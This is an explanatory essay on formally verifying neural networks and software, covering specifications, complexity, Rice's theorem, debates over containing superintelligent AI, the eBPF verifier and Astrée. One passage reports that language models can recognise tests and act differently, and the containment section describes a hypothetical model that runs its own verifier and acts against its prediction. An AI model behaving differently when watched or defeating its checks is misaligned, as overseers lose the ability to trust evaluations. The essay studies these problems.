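# Restricting neural network model classes so that behavioural properties can be verified

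## Networks, behavioural properties and verifiers

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a neural network behaves in a stated way on every input from some range, including inputs nobody has tried. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training algorithm sets the weights from examples, so no engineer writes the rule that the network follows, and reading the weights rarely reveals it. Proof is of practical interest because developers cannot yet guarantee that AI systems will always behave as intended, as the British government's AI Security Institute wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

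### Two kinds of network

A feedforward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) define a layer by a weight matrix A, a bias vector b and an activation function f. The layer maps an input vector x to f(Ax + b). Each row of A, with the corresponding entry in b, defines one neuron, which computes a weighted sum t of its inputs.

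In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, the neuron then outputs max(0, t). If t is positive, the neuron is on and outputs t; otherwise it is off and outputs zero. The activation pattern is the list of which neurons are on for a given input. As long as the pattern stays the same, the network computes one linear formula, so a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Three such neurons can compute the larger of two numbers exactly, because max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

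Language models such as Claude and GPT are transformers. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token by a vector. Its distinctive operation is attention, which computes a score at each position for every position it can draw on, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the vectors from those positions. The conversion is usually softmax, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. A transformer layer is an attention step followed by a small feedforward network applied at every position, and large models stack dozens of these layers. The last layer yields a probability for each possible next token, and the model generates text by picking a token, appending it to the text and running again. A transformer is harder to reason about than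 a ReLU network because its input varies in length and because the exponentials and products inside attention mean that it is not piecewise linear.

### What testing leaves open

Developers mostly check networks by running them on examples. A small network in Bollig's notes happens to show how badly this can mislead. It has the same three-neuron layout as the maximum network above, but weights such as 0.33 and −0.1 make it hard to tell at a glance what it computes. It returns 3.049 on the input (3, 2), 9.026 on (4, 9) and 92.79 on (4, 93). Someone who saw only these results would guess that the network computes the maximum with a small error.

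The guess is wrong because the network's output can never fall below 0.07. The output layer multiplies the three ReLU outputs, which are never negative, by positive weights and then adds 0.07. On the input (−10, −10), for example, the network returns 0.07, although the maximum is −10. Tests that used only positive numbers would miss this failure, but we can prove it exists by checking the signs of the weights.

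A failed test proves that a network violates a property, but a passed test shows only that the property holds for the input tried, and even a short interval of real numbers contains infinitely many others. Language models can also recognise that they are being tested, which may affect what they do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's finding that, in 43% of the audit transcripts it scored for its model Claude Mythos 5.2, internal readouts linked the model's recognition of a test to a choice it made.

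Consider now an even smaller network,

N(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for inputs x from 0 to 2.

The network has two neurons, and the output layer subtracts the second from the first. For x between 0 and 1, the second neuron is off and the output is x. For x between 1 and 2, both neurons are on and the output is x − (x − 1) = 1. The output's exact range is therefore 0 to 1, so it is never below −0.5. These two cases cover every number in the interval, which no finite number of tests could do.

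### From properties to specifications

A behavioural property is a statement about which outputs a model gives on which inputs, regardless of its internal code or weights. An example is "the output is never below −0.5". The one-neuron network 1 − ReLU(1 − x) gives the same outputs as N everywhere from 0 to 2, so it has the same behavioural properties on that range, although its weights are different. "The network has two neurons" is not a behavioural property, because it is true of N but not of the one-neuron network.

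A specification is a behavioural property written precisely enough for a machine to check. Most specifications in the field have the form given in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025): for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x)). Here f is the network, the precondition P defines the permitted inputs, and the postcondition Q defines what must be true of the output. For the example network, P is 0 ≤ x ≤ 2 and Q is N(x) ≥ −0.5.

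Researchers have studied adversarial robustness more than any other specification. It requires that small changes to an input leave a classifier's answer unchanged. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses a version in which P allows every input x that differs from a reference input x₀ by at most ε in each coordinate. For an image, no pixel value changes by more than ε. Q requires the classifier to give the same answer for x as for x₀.

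Some useful properties compare two runs, so they do not fit that shape directly. Bollig gives several examples. A fairness specification for a lending model requires the same decision for any two applicants who differ only in sensitive features such as gender. An equivalence specification requires two networks to give the same answer on every input in a set, which would let an engineer replace a large network with a small one without changing any answers on that set. Tools have been slow to support such properties. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), VNN-LIB, the standard file format for specifications, could not express properties that apply one network several times until version 2.0 came out in 2026.

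Many behavioural properties have no formal specification. People easily understand "this classifier labels a picture as a dog exactly when the picture shows a dog", but to check it a machine would need a formula that separates pictures of dogs from all others. Bollig remarks that anyone who had such a formula would probably not need the neural network.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is an algorithm that takes a model and a specification and reports whether the specification holds on every permitted input. It is sound if it never reports that a specification holds when the specification fails. It is complete if it reports that a specification holds whenever the specification does hold. Neither soundness nor completeness is enough alone, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "holds" is complete.

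The scoring in the annual competition that Ladner and colleagues describe shows that the field treats a wrong answer as much worse than no answer. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof that the specification holds or for a correct counterexample, meaning a permitted input on which the network violates the specification. It earns nothing for answering "unknown" or running out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance, so when two tools disagree, they require the one that reports a violation to produce a working counterexample. This is reasonable because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once.

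Verification algorithms usually treat weights and inputs as real numbers, but computers round every result to a limited number of digits, so a proof about the ideal network can fail for the one that runs on a chip. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that met the constraints only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 Ladner and colleagues required the input to satisfy the specification exactly. If the output misses the specification by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but its counterexample no longer counts against another tool's proof. They call this rule a compromise because the reference calculation also rounds.

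Rounding can also affect the verifier. Several methods that claim to be both sound and complete pass the problem to a general-purpose solver, and *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) warns that such solvers may contain heuristics that break soundness. Soundness is therefore always relative to the arithmetic that a proof assumes.

### Decidable and tractable

A problem is decidable if some algorithm always halts with the right answer, however long it takes. Rice's theorem shows that no such algorithm exists for any non-trivial behavioural property of arbitrary computer programs. A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem's description.

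The gap between the two is easiest to see in a network whose input is a string of L bits. A verifier can run the network on each of the 2^L possible strings, compare each output with the specification, and report "holds" if it finds no violation. As long as every run finishes and the specification is easy to evaluate, this procedure always halts and is sound and complete, so verification for such networks is decidable.

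But each extra input bit doubles the work of checking every input. With 20 bits there are about a million inputs, which a computer can check quickly. With 64 bits, a machine that ran the network a billion times a second would need about 585 years. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, tiny by modern standards, takes 6,272 bits at eight bits per pixel, and the number of possible images has 1,889 digits. So a proof that a verification problem is decidable may have no practical use. Enumeration also fails when the inputs are real numbers or strings of unlimited length, because the list never ends. The problem may then be undecidable, and a proof that it is decidable needs a different argument.

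### How hard is hard?

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no problems by the time or memory that they require. Six classes matter for verification:

- **P**: some algorithm solves the problem in polynomial time.
- **NP**: every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. "Does some input of L bits violate the specification?" is in NP, because the violating input is the certificate.
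- **co-NP**: every "no" has such a certificate. "Does the specification hold on all inputs of L bits?" is in co-NP, because one counterexample proves that it does not.
- **PSPACE**: some algorithm solves the problem with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Trying all 2^L inputs fits here, since each run can reuse the memory of the last.
- **NEXPTIME**: as NP, except that the certificate may be exponentially long and the check may take exponential time.
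- **EXPSPACE**: some algorithm solves the problem with an exponential amount of memory.

P lies inside both NP and co-NP. Those two lie inside PSPACE, which lies inside NEXPTIME, which in turn lies inside EXPSPACE. A problem is hard for a class if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for everything in the class. It is complete for the class if it also belongs to it. (This use of "complete" has nothing to do with complete verifiers.)

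Whether P equals NP is the best-known open question in computer science. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) illustrates it with Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a finished one takes seconds. Most computer scientists believe that the classes differ. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson lowered his probability for this from 97% to 95% after AI systems refuted a related conjecture, the exponential-time hypothesis (*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson, 2026). He later put it at 96%, in November 2026.

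The refuted hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment makes a logical formula true, where the formula is built from clauses of three variables or their negations. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes OpenAI's algorithm, whose running time has an exponent that grows like n·log log n/√(log n), slightly more slowly than n. This is still far from polynomial, but NP-completeness alone no longer implies that a verifier must take time exponential in n, and lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis no longer have that justification.

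The larger classes NEXPTIME and EXPSPACE provably contain problems outside P, so a verification problem that is hard for either class has no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP.

All such results concern the hardest problems in a class. For instance, finding a violation in a ReLU network is NP-complete, so unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time verifier is both sound and complete for all ReLU networks. Yet N is a ReLU network, and two lines of arithmetic were enough to check it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that the number of non-linear steps drives the worst case. With k ReLU neurons, there can be up to 2^k activation patterns, and a verifier may have to consider a large share of them. Networks with more than a few million neurons remain a challenge for existing tools. But a hardness proof requires only that some networks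 in the class be hard to verify, so it no longer applies if engineers can agree to build networks from a smaller class that excludes those.

A model class is the set of all models that a given architecture, arithmetic and set of constraints allow. A restriction is any limit on architecture, arithmetic, inputs or training that makes the class smaller. Restrictions reduce capability, since the class may no longer be able to represent some functions, or the model may have to be larger, less accurate or slower. In the extreme case, a class that contains only constant functions is easy to verify but has no practical use.

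Given a model class M and a set S of specifications, is there an algorithm that, for every model in M and every specification in S, halts and reports "holds" exactly when the model satisfies the specification? If so, how does its running time grow with the size of the model, the input and the specification? And what can the models in M still do?

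## What Rice's theorem rules out and what it leaves open

Rice proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953) that if the model class M contains every computer program, no such algorithm exists for any specification that some programs meet and others do not. Several researchers have since used the theorem to argue that nobody can verify the safety of an advanced AI. This argument applies only to systems that meet all of the theorem's premises, and many neural networks do not.

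### The theorem and its proof

A program may run forever on some inputs, in which case it returns nothing for them. Two programs compute the same function if they halt on the same inputs and return the same output for each. In its usual modern form, the theorem concerns any property P of programs that meets two conditions:

- If two programs compute the same function, P holds for both or for neither.
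- P holds for at least one program and fails for at least one.

For every such P, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always halt with the right answer to the question "does P hold?"

The first condition makes P a behavioural property, and the second makes it non-trivial. Rice's original version concerns the set of outputs a program can produce, rather than which output it gives for each input, but a similar argument proves both versions.

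The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this in every case. Suppose one could. Then we could write a program D that takes the text of any program p, uses the algorithm to find out whether p halts when given its own text, and then loops forever if p halts and halts if p does not. Given its own text, D would halt exactly when it does not halt, which is impossible.

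Now suppose that some verifier V decides a non-trivial behavioural property P.

1. Let LOOP be a program that never halts on any input. Assume that P fails for LOOP. (If P holds for LOOP, use "not P" instead, since V decides that too once we swap its answers.)
2. Because P is non-trivial, it holds for some program. Call that program B.
3. Take any program A and any input i, and write a new program T. On input x, T runs A on i, discards the result, then runs B on x and returns B's output.
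4. If A halts on i, T computes the same function as B, so P holds for T. If A runs forever on i, T never reaches B. It then computes the same function as LOOP, so P fails for T.
5. Give the text of T to V. Its answer reveals whether A halts on i. Since this works for every A and i, V solves the halting problem, which is impossible.

Nobody has to run T. For a safety property such as "never outputs the word *fire*", T runs A on i and then outputs *fire*, so T is safe exactly when A runs forever on i.

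### What happens when a premise fails

The theorem assumes that V handles every program, including T for every choice of A and i. A verifier for a smaller class may well exist, as Rice acknowledged: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." Some programming languages rely on restricting the class of programs they accept. A commenter in the forum thread *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* gives the example of Coq, whose type checker (a program that inspects code before it runs) accepts only programs that halt. Coq also rejects some programs that would have halted.

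Other properties can remain undecidable even when every program in the class halts. Given any program A and input i, we can write a program that takes two whole numbers a and b, runs A on i for a steps, and returns a + b − 1 if A has halted by then and a + b otherwise. This program halts on every input, but it adds correctly for all a and b only if A never halts on i. A verifier that could decide whether such programs add correctly would therefore solve the halting problem.

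Rice proved that non-trivial properties of a program's whole set of outputs remain undecidable even if the verifier handles only programs that always halt. They are undecidable even for the primitive recursive functions, which are roughly those a program can compute using loops whose length is set before they start. If a program always halts, the verifier can find out what it does on any one input by running it. Running it can settle what it does on all inputs only if there are finitely many of them. For example, if a and b have at most ten bits each, a verifier can check the odd adder by trying every pair.

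The theorem also assumes that P is a property of the function a program computes, not of its code. "Contains no instruction that opens a network connection" is a property of the code, and a verifier can decide it by reading the text. Such properties can still help prove behaviour, since a program with no such instruction cannot open a connection by itself. However, finding the instruction does not prove that the program opens a connection, because the program may never reach it.

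Whether a property is trivial depends on the class of models. "The output is between 0 and 1" is non-trivial for programs in general, but it is trivial for a class of networks whose final operation clips the output to that range. A verifier for that class can report that the property holds without checking the weights.

The last premise is that the verifier always halts and never errs. A verifier that need not halt can search for violations. To check "never outputs k", it runs the program on all inputs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and stops if k appears. This eventually finds a violation if there is one, but otherwise it runs forever, and the user can never tell whether a violation is still to come. A verifier that may return "unknown" can always halt and never give a wrong answer. By Rice's theorem, it must return "unknown" for infinitely many programs, because if there were only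 finitely many, adding a table of their answers would produce a verifier that decides every program, which the theorem rules out.

### Undecidability arguments about AI

The best-known application to AI is *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021). The paper models a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human as a program R, which takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world through its output. To contain the AI, a controller would have to block R whenever running it on D would harm humans, and allow it otherwise. The paper assumes a precise definition of harm.

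Their proof uses a program called HaltHarm. It takes any Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory) and an input for it, runs the machine on that input, and then calls a routine that harms humans. The simulated machine cannot affect the outside world, so HaltHarm does harm exactly when the machine halts. HaltHarm is the program T from the proof above, with the harmful routine in place of B. Therefore, no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will harm humans.

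The result so far concerns arbitrary programs. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that the superintelligence must be able to simulate every Turing machine and that the world may supply any machine as input. They consider verifying a restricted class of programs, but write that this approach "cannot be useful to the containment of superintelligence". They argue that a machine able to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need a general-purpose programming language and the whole world as its input. Their theorem does not establish this claim about what capable AI requires. They also accept that approximate checking could work with an arbitrarily small but positive error rate.

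In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) start from the same theorem and reach a more constructive conclusion. They assume a computable judge function, which takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. They show that no verifier could tell, for every AI model, whether the model's output would be acceptable on every input. Their counterexample is a model that contains its own code and a copy of the verifier, and runs the verifier on itself. If the verifier reports that the model is aligned, the model gives an unacceptable output on some input; if the verifier reports that it is misaligned, the model gives only acceptable outputs, so the verifier is wrong in both cases.

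The expanded version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), stresses that undecidability rules out only attempts to check arbitrary models after they are built. Developers could instead build alignment into the architecture by starting with a finite set of models and operations that they have proved to have the desired property, and combining them only in ways that preserve it.

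Melo and colleagues' general strategy is sound, but the details cover less than the conclusion suggests. They show only that halting survives composition, so a finite stack of layers that each halt will also halt. Most behavioural properties do not carry over so easily. Two networks that never output 7 when used alone may output 7 when one feeds the other, if the second was safe only on the inputs it used to receive. For other properties, they rely mainly on a filter that replaces any output the judge rejects. The odd adder is a counterexample to their claim that guaranteed halting makes a system's other non-trivial properties decidable. The claim is true of their worked example, a feedforward network with L-bit inputs, because there are only 2^L inputs to try.

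*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar argument, combining Turing's result with Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably.

### One safe program is enough

Researchers connected with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge replied to Alfonseca and colleagues within weeks. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that developers want to know about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. An engineer building a calculator needs one program that adds and a reason to believe that it does, not a test that sorts all possible programs into those that add and those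 that do not.

Undecidability cannot apply to a single program. For any one program and property, the right answer is either "holds" or "fails", so one of two trivial algorithms prints it, although we may not know which. A single program can still have a property that cannot be proved. One example is a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics and outputs *fire* if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program is safe, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem this cannot be proved from those axioms. CSER responds that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort.

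CSER also questions the assumption that a superintelligence must be able to run any program. Developers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, and the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper can in principle simulate any program, but we would hardly call people unpredictable in principle for that reason.

This proposed restriction would reduce capability. Melo and colleagues cite work that places agents able to write and run their own code at the highest level of autonomy, and such agents execute programs that their developers never saw. But even a system that runs arbitrary programs can have provable properties. For example, an interpreter with no instruction for deleting files will never delete one, whatever program it runs. Alfonseca and colleagues reach their conclusion because they include a harmful operation in R's language,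 and the simulated program can determine whether R reaches that operation.

The reply from Cambridge acknowledges that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice and calls their unintended consequences a great potential source of risk.

### Properties that depend on how a machine works

In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) objects that many properties people want from AI are not purely behavioural, so Rice's theorem does not apply to them. Fox calls any set of machines a trait. A trait is semantic if machines that compute the same function either all have it or all lack it, and syntactic otherwise. Rice's theorem covers only the non-trivial semantic traits.

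A non-trivial trait that includes a time limit is syntactic, because adding useless loops to any machine produces a slower one that computes the same function. Fox conjectures that intelligence and morality both include a time limit. People would hardly call a chatbot intelligent if it took a year to answer each question, and if a self-driving bus takes too long to compute a response before a crash, the effect is the same as doing nothing. Containment may also depend on the internal process. If a machine writes a secret into its memory and erases it before giving a harmless output, anyone watching the memory will still have learned the secret.

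Fox concludes that Alfonseca and colleagues were wrong to infer from Rice's theorem that no algorithm can recognise an intelligent machine, and that the question remains open. This objection is logically correct, but it weakens their result about harm less, because they derive that result directly from the halting problem. Fox agrees that containment is undecidable if, as in their definition, it depends only on a machine's outputs.

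A time limit doesn't make a property easier to decide either. Take the trait "never outputs k, and always answers within n³ steps", where n is the length of the input and we allow some fixed extra time for short inputs. Given any program A and input i, write a new program that, whatever its own input, simulates A on i for as long as the limit allows, outputs k if A halts in that time, and outputs 0 otherwise. The new program always meets the limit. Longer inputs allow longer simulations, so it has the trait exactly when A never halts on i. The trait is syntactic, so Rice's theorem doesn't cover it, but it is still undecidable, as Fox warns syntactic traits can be. For verification, the useful way to avoid undecidability is again to limit the inputs or what the machines can compute.

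### Is a trained network an arbitrary program?

CSER's reply works best for software that people write. A programmer who writes a sorting routine knows why it sorts, and a proof can follow the same reasoning. Nobody has comparable knowledge of a large trained network. Fox raises this problem, quoting the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote that a machine viewed as a black box "might as well have arrived from outer space". If developers obtain a program by search and cannot explain it, they again seem to have to check whatever program they are given.

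Opacity does not make a problem undecidable. Developers choose the architecture before training, and training only sets the weights. With 1,000 weights of 16 bits each, there are at most 2^16,000 possible networks, a vast but finite number. A feedforward network with a fixed number of layers also performs the same limited amount of computation on every input. No choice of weights can make it run an arbitrary program A for as long as A needs, so the construction in Rice's proof cannot be carried out within this class. A verifier can also use the network's structure, because we know what kinds of operations it performs and in what order, even if we don't understand its weights.

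The rejoinder is right that a trained network comes without the explanation that would guide a proof, so the verifier has to find that explanation from the weights alone. For a feedforward network, this search is possible in principle but may take far too long.

### Finite machines

Real computers have finite memory, so Rice's theorem does not rule out deciding their behaviour in principle. A machine with m bits of memory has 2^m possible states. If it receives no new input, its current state determines what it does next, so a machine still running after 2^m steps must have repeated a state and will loop forever. We can therefore decide whether it halts by running it for 2^m steps. If the set of possible inputs is finite, we can decide any property of its outputs by doing this for each input.

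The reply is correct, but it helps little, because each extra bit of memory doubles the number of states, just as each extra input bit doubles the number of inputs. Melo and colleagues contrast 2^80 states, which they treat as a workable limit, with the 2^1,000,000 states of a machine with only 125 kilobytes of memory. Even tiny machines can run for a very long time. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of "busy beavers", machines that write as many symbols as possible before halting. One with five states halts after 47,176,870 steps, and one with six states runs for more than 10^36,534 steps.

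Melo and colleagues add that checking any finite computer takes a much larger one, which would need a still larger one to check it, and so on. This overstates the memory required, because the method above needs only about twice the memory of the machine it checks, with m bits to hold the simulated state and m bits to count the steps. Its running time, however, becomes impractical as m grows. The regress is also avoidable, because the checking program is short enough for a person to prove correct.

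Even a cleverer verifier could not avoid the wait for arbitrary programs, because no general method of prediction is much faster than running the program. Suppose a verifier could always predict, in far fewer than t steps, whether a program will output k within t steps. The self-checking model that Melo and colleagues describe would then have time to run the verifier on itself and do the opposite of what it predicted within the t steps, which would make the prediction wrong.

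That argument requires a program that can run its own verifier, which a small feedforward network cannot do. Running such a network once takes little computation, so the difficulty comes from the number of inputs. The structure of the model class determines whether a verifier can avoid trying all 2^L of them.

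## How software is verified: restricted languages, sound approximation and supplied proofs

Ordinary software has the same problem, since even a small program usually has too many inputs to try. Engineers verify it by restricting which programs people may write, by using a verifier that sometimes raises a false alarm, or by supplying a proof that a small program can check. Many systems combine these methods, and each either limits what programs can do or requires human labour.

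### Languages in which every program halts

In a total language, every program halts on every input. Most total languages guarantee this by limiting recursion, where a function calls itself. In Coq, now called Rocq, a function may normally call itself only on a smaller piece of its input, such as a list without its first element. The list eventually becomes empty, so the calls must stop, and a checker can confirm this from the function's text.

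Large and useful programs fit within this limit. CompCert, a compiler that translates C into machine instructions, is written mostly in Coq's language, according to its documentation (CompCert, 2025).

Still, no total language can express its own interpreter. Suppose one could, and let I(p, x) return whatever program p returns on input x. Then the language also contains the program D(p) = I(p, p) + 1. If d is the text of D, then D(d) = I(d, d) + 1 = D(d) + 1, which no number satisfies. Manuel Blum proved that some other functions can be expressed in a total language but need far longer programs there.

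Totality also guarantees only that a program halts. The odd adder described earlier halts on every input, yet no algorithm can decide for every such program whether it adds correctly. Engineers who want to check more than termination therefore add further limits, even in languages that are not total. Holzmann's *The Power of 10* (2006) proposed ten rules for safety-critical C code at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. One rule bans recursion and "goto" jumps, and another requires every loop to have a fixed upper bound that a tool can easily confirm. Without recursion, no chain of function calls loops back on itself, so a tool can follow every chain to its end and calculate how much stack memory the program needs. The rules make some code awkward to write. To search a tree, for instance, a programmer has to replace a short recursive function with a loop and a list of fixed size.

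### The eBPF verifier

Holzmann's rules rely on programmers to follow them, whereas Linux automatically enforces its rules for eBPF programs. These are small programs that users load into the kernel, the core of the operating system, for tasks such as filtering network traffic. They run at full speed with the kernel's privileges, so a bad one could corrupt memory, leak secrets or hang the computer, as eBPF Docs' *Verifier* explains. The kernel therefore runs a verifier on each program before accepting it. The specification is mostly the same for all programs. For example, each must terminate and must not read memory outside its permitted areas.

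*eBPF verifier*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, describes the procedure. The verifier first maps which instructions can follow which, and rejects any program with instructions that can never run. It then simulates the program along every path from the first instruction, tracking what is known about each value rather than the value itself. For each register (a processor slot that holds one number) and each slot of stack memory, it records whether the program has written to it and whether it holds an ordinary number or a pointer to a particular kind of memory. For numbers, it also records the smallest and largest possible values and which bits are certain.

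When a program reads one byte from a network packet, the verifier records its range as 0 to 255. If the program multiplies the byte by 14, the range becomes 0 to 3,570, and the lowest bit must be 0 because 14 is even. At a condition, the verifier splits the range. If a register holds a value from 10 to 30 and the program tests whether it exceeds 20, one path continues with 21 to 30 and the other with 10 to 20.

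Conditions also let the verifier check memory access. A program that reads the first 14 bytes of a packet must first test that the packet is at least that long. On the path where the test succeeds, the verifier marks those 14 bytes as readable. If the programmer leaves out the test, the verifier rejects the program, even if every packet on the network is long enough.

A program with n conditions in a row can have 2^n paths, so the verifier avoids repeating work where possible. When it returns to an instruction, it compares its current records with those from earlier visits. It drops the current path if an earlier visit covered all the values that are possible now and the verifier found no violation from there. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A*, the verifier explores at most 1 million instructions, and a program may use at most 512 bytes of stack. An instruction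 counts each time the verifier simulates it, and the verifier rejects any program that exceeds the instruction limit, even if the program is safe.

Loops use up this budget quickly. Before version 5.3 of the kernel, the verifier rejected every loop, so programmers had the compiler write out each repetition in full. Newer versions accept loops that provably end, but the verifier generally simulates them one iteration at a time. eBPF Docs' *Loops in BPF* describes a loop that scans the body of a packet. The packet's length is a 16-bit number, so the verifier may have to simulate up to 65,535 iterations and soon runs out of budget. The suggested fix is to scan at most 100 bytes, which lets the program pass but leaves the rest of the packet unexamined. For longer loops, the kernel has offered a helper function since version 5.17 that repeats a piece of code up to about 8 million times. The helper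 guarantees termination, so the verifier need not simulate every repetition.

The verifier also rejects some safe programs that are short and have no loops. Sun (2025) gives an example in *bpf*, a proposal to extend the verifier. The program starts with a random 32-bit number and replaces every bit with the number's sign bit, which produces all zeros or all ones. It then keeps only the bits that are also set in −134, so the result is either 0 or −134. If the result equals −136, the program reads a register that it has never written to, which the rules forbid. The result can never be −136, but the verifier records each bit separately, so it loses the fact that all 32 bits were equal. Every bit set in −136 is also set in −134, so the verifier treats −136 as possible, follows that path, finds the forbidden read and rejects the program.

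Programmers can't easily predict such failures. According to the kernel documentation, the only way to find out whether the verifier will accept a program is to try to load it.

### Abstract interpretation

The eBPF verifier's ranges and bit records are a sound approximation, which covers everything a program can do and possibly some things it cannot. Patrick and Radhia Cousot published the general theory, called abstract interpretation, in 1977. An abstract interpreter runs a program on sets of values instead of single values. It describes each set in a simple form, such as an interval, and ensures that the set after each step contains every value the program could have at that point. If nothing in these sets violates the specification, no run of the program does. If something does, the program may have a bug, or the description may be too coarse and the result a false alarm.

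The following program shows how a false alarm arises:

```
x = any whole number from 0 to 10
y = x + 1
z = y - x
w = 100 / z
```

The value of z is always 1, so the division is safe. Interval analysis tracks only the range of each variable, which is [0, 10] for x and [1, 11] for y. For z, it subtracts the largest x from the smallest y, and the smallest x from the largest y, which gives [1 − 10, 11 − 0] = [−9, 11]. This interval contains 0, so the analysis reports a possible division by zero. The interval is this wide because the analysis allows combinations such as y = 1 and x = 10, which cannot occur together.

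A finer abstraction also keeps bounds on the difference between each pair of variables. After the second line, it records that y − x lies in [1, 1]. The third line then gives z the interval [1, 1], and the alarm disappears. This precision takes more memory and time. For 1,000 variables, intervals need 2,000 numbers, and lower and upper bounds on every difference need another 999,000. Difference bounds still lead to false alarms on some programs, for example when safety depends on the product of two variables. By Rice's theorem, no sound analysis that always halts can avoid false alarms on every program.

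Abstract interpretation can also cover many iterations of a loop at once. For example, if a counter i starts at 0 and increases by 1 as long as it is below 1,000, then i lies in [0, 999] at the start of the loop body and in [1, 1000] after the increase. Only values below 1,000 go round again, and [0, 999] already includes them, so the analysis can stop. Zingerman (2026), in *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier*, added this method to a prototype of the eBPF verifier and tested it on about 6,700 programs. Of the 382 programs that had taken more than 10,000 simulated instructions to verify, 89 took less than half as much work with the prototype. However, the prototype failed to verify 38 programs that the existing verifier accepts. Five of them hit the limit of 1 million instructions, and the other 33 failed after very few instructions.

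An approximation is also sound only if its programmers implement every operation correctly. *Fixing Latent Unsound Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier* (2024) describes a four-year effort to prove that the verifier's value tracking is correct. This effort uncovered operations that were unsound on their own, although a later step in the verifier corrected their results.

### Astrée and the Airbus flight software

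Abstract interpretation has had notable success with aircraft software. Astrée, an analyser from the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris, checks C programs for run-time errors, such as division by zero or reading past the end of an array. According to ENS's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, in November 2003 it proved that the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340 contained none. The program had 132,000 lines, and the analysis took 1 hour 20 minutes on an ordinary PC. Cousot, Cousot and colleagues (2005) report that Astrée completed such proofs without false alarms. In 2004 the team extended it to the A380's flight control software, which has about a million lines according to Cousot (2007).

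Reaching zero alarms matters because a person must investigate every alarm. If one in every hundred lines of the A340 software had raised an alarm, engineers would have had to examine 1,320 alarms to find any real error. Souyris and Delmas describe in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* how Airbus tunes the analyser until the few initial false alarms are gone.

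The programs were unusually easy to analyse. Engineers generate much of this code automatically from control diagrams, and it repeatedly reads the sensors, calculates, and sets the controls. Astrée's developers designed abstractions for the calculations in this code, such as digital filters. In another talk, Cousot (2007) describes restricting the family of programs as a way to get few or no false alarms.

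The results were worse outside that family. AstréeA, a successor, targets avionics software in which several tasks run at once and can interrupt each other. According to the French research funder ANR, after four years of work AstréeA could analyse a program of 1.6 million lines, but with many alarms. So the low number of alarms on the A340 depended heavily on the type of program, not only on the quality of the analyser.

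The A340 proof also covers only run-time errors. A program that never divides by zero could still move the rudder the wrong way.

### Proofs and small checkers

To prove more than the absence of crashes, engineers usually supply the proof themselves. A formal proof is a list of steps, each applying a fixed rule, such as the rule that "A" follows from "A and B". Finding a proof may take years, but a checker only has to confirm that every step follows a rule and that the last step is the desired statement. The checker can be small enough to inspect, and nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof.

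In Sun's proposal for eBPF, the verifier sends any condition it cannot prove to a general-purpose solver outside the kernel, which returns a proof for a checker inside the kernel. Such solvers have more than 500,000 lines of code, while the checker has only about 5,000. For the example with −136, the solver's proof has 715 steps. With this change, the verifier accepted 403 of 512 programs that it had previously rejected. Fink (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF*, proposes that each program arrive with a certificate of its safety, so that the kernel no longer has to search for an argument. A prototype handles a subset of eBPF programs.

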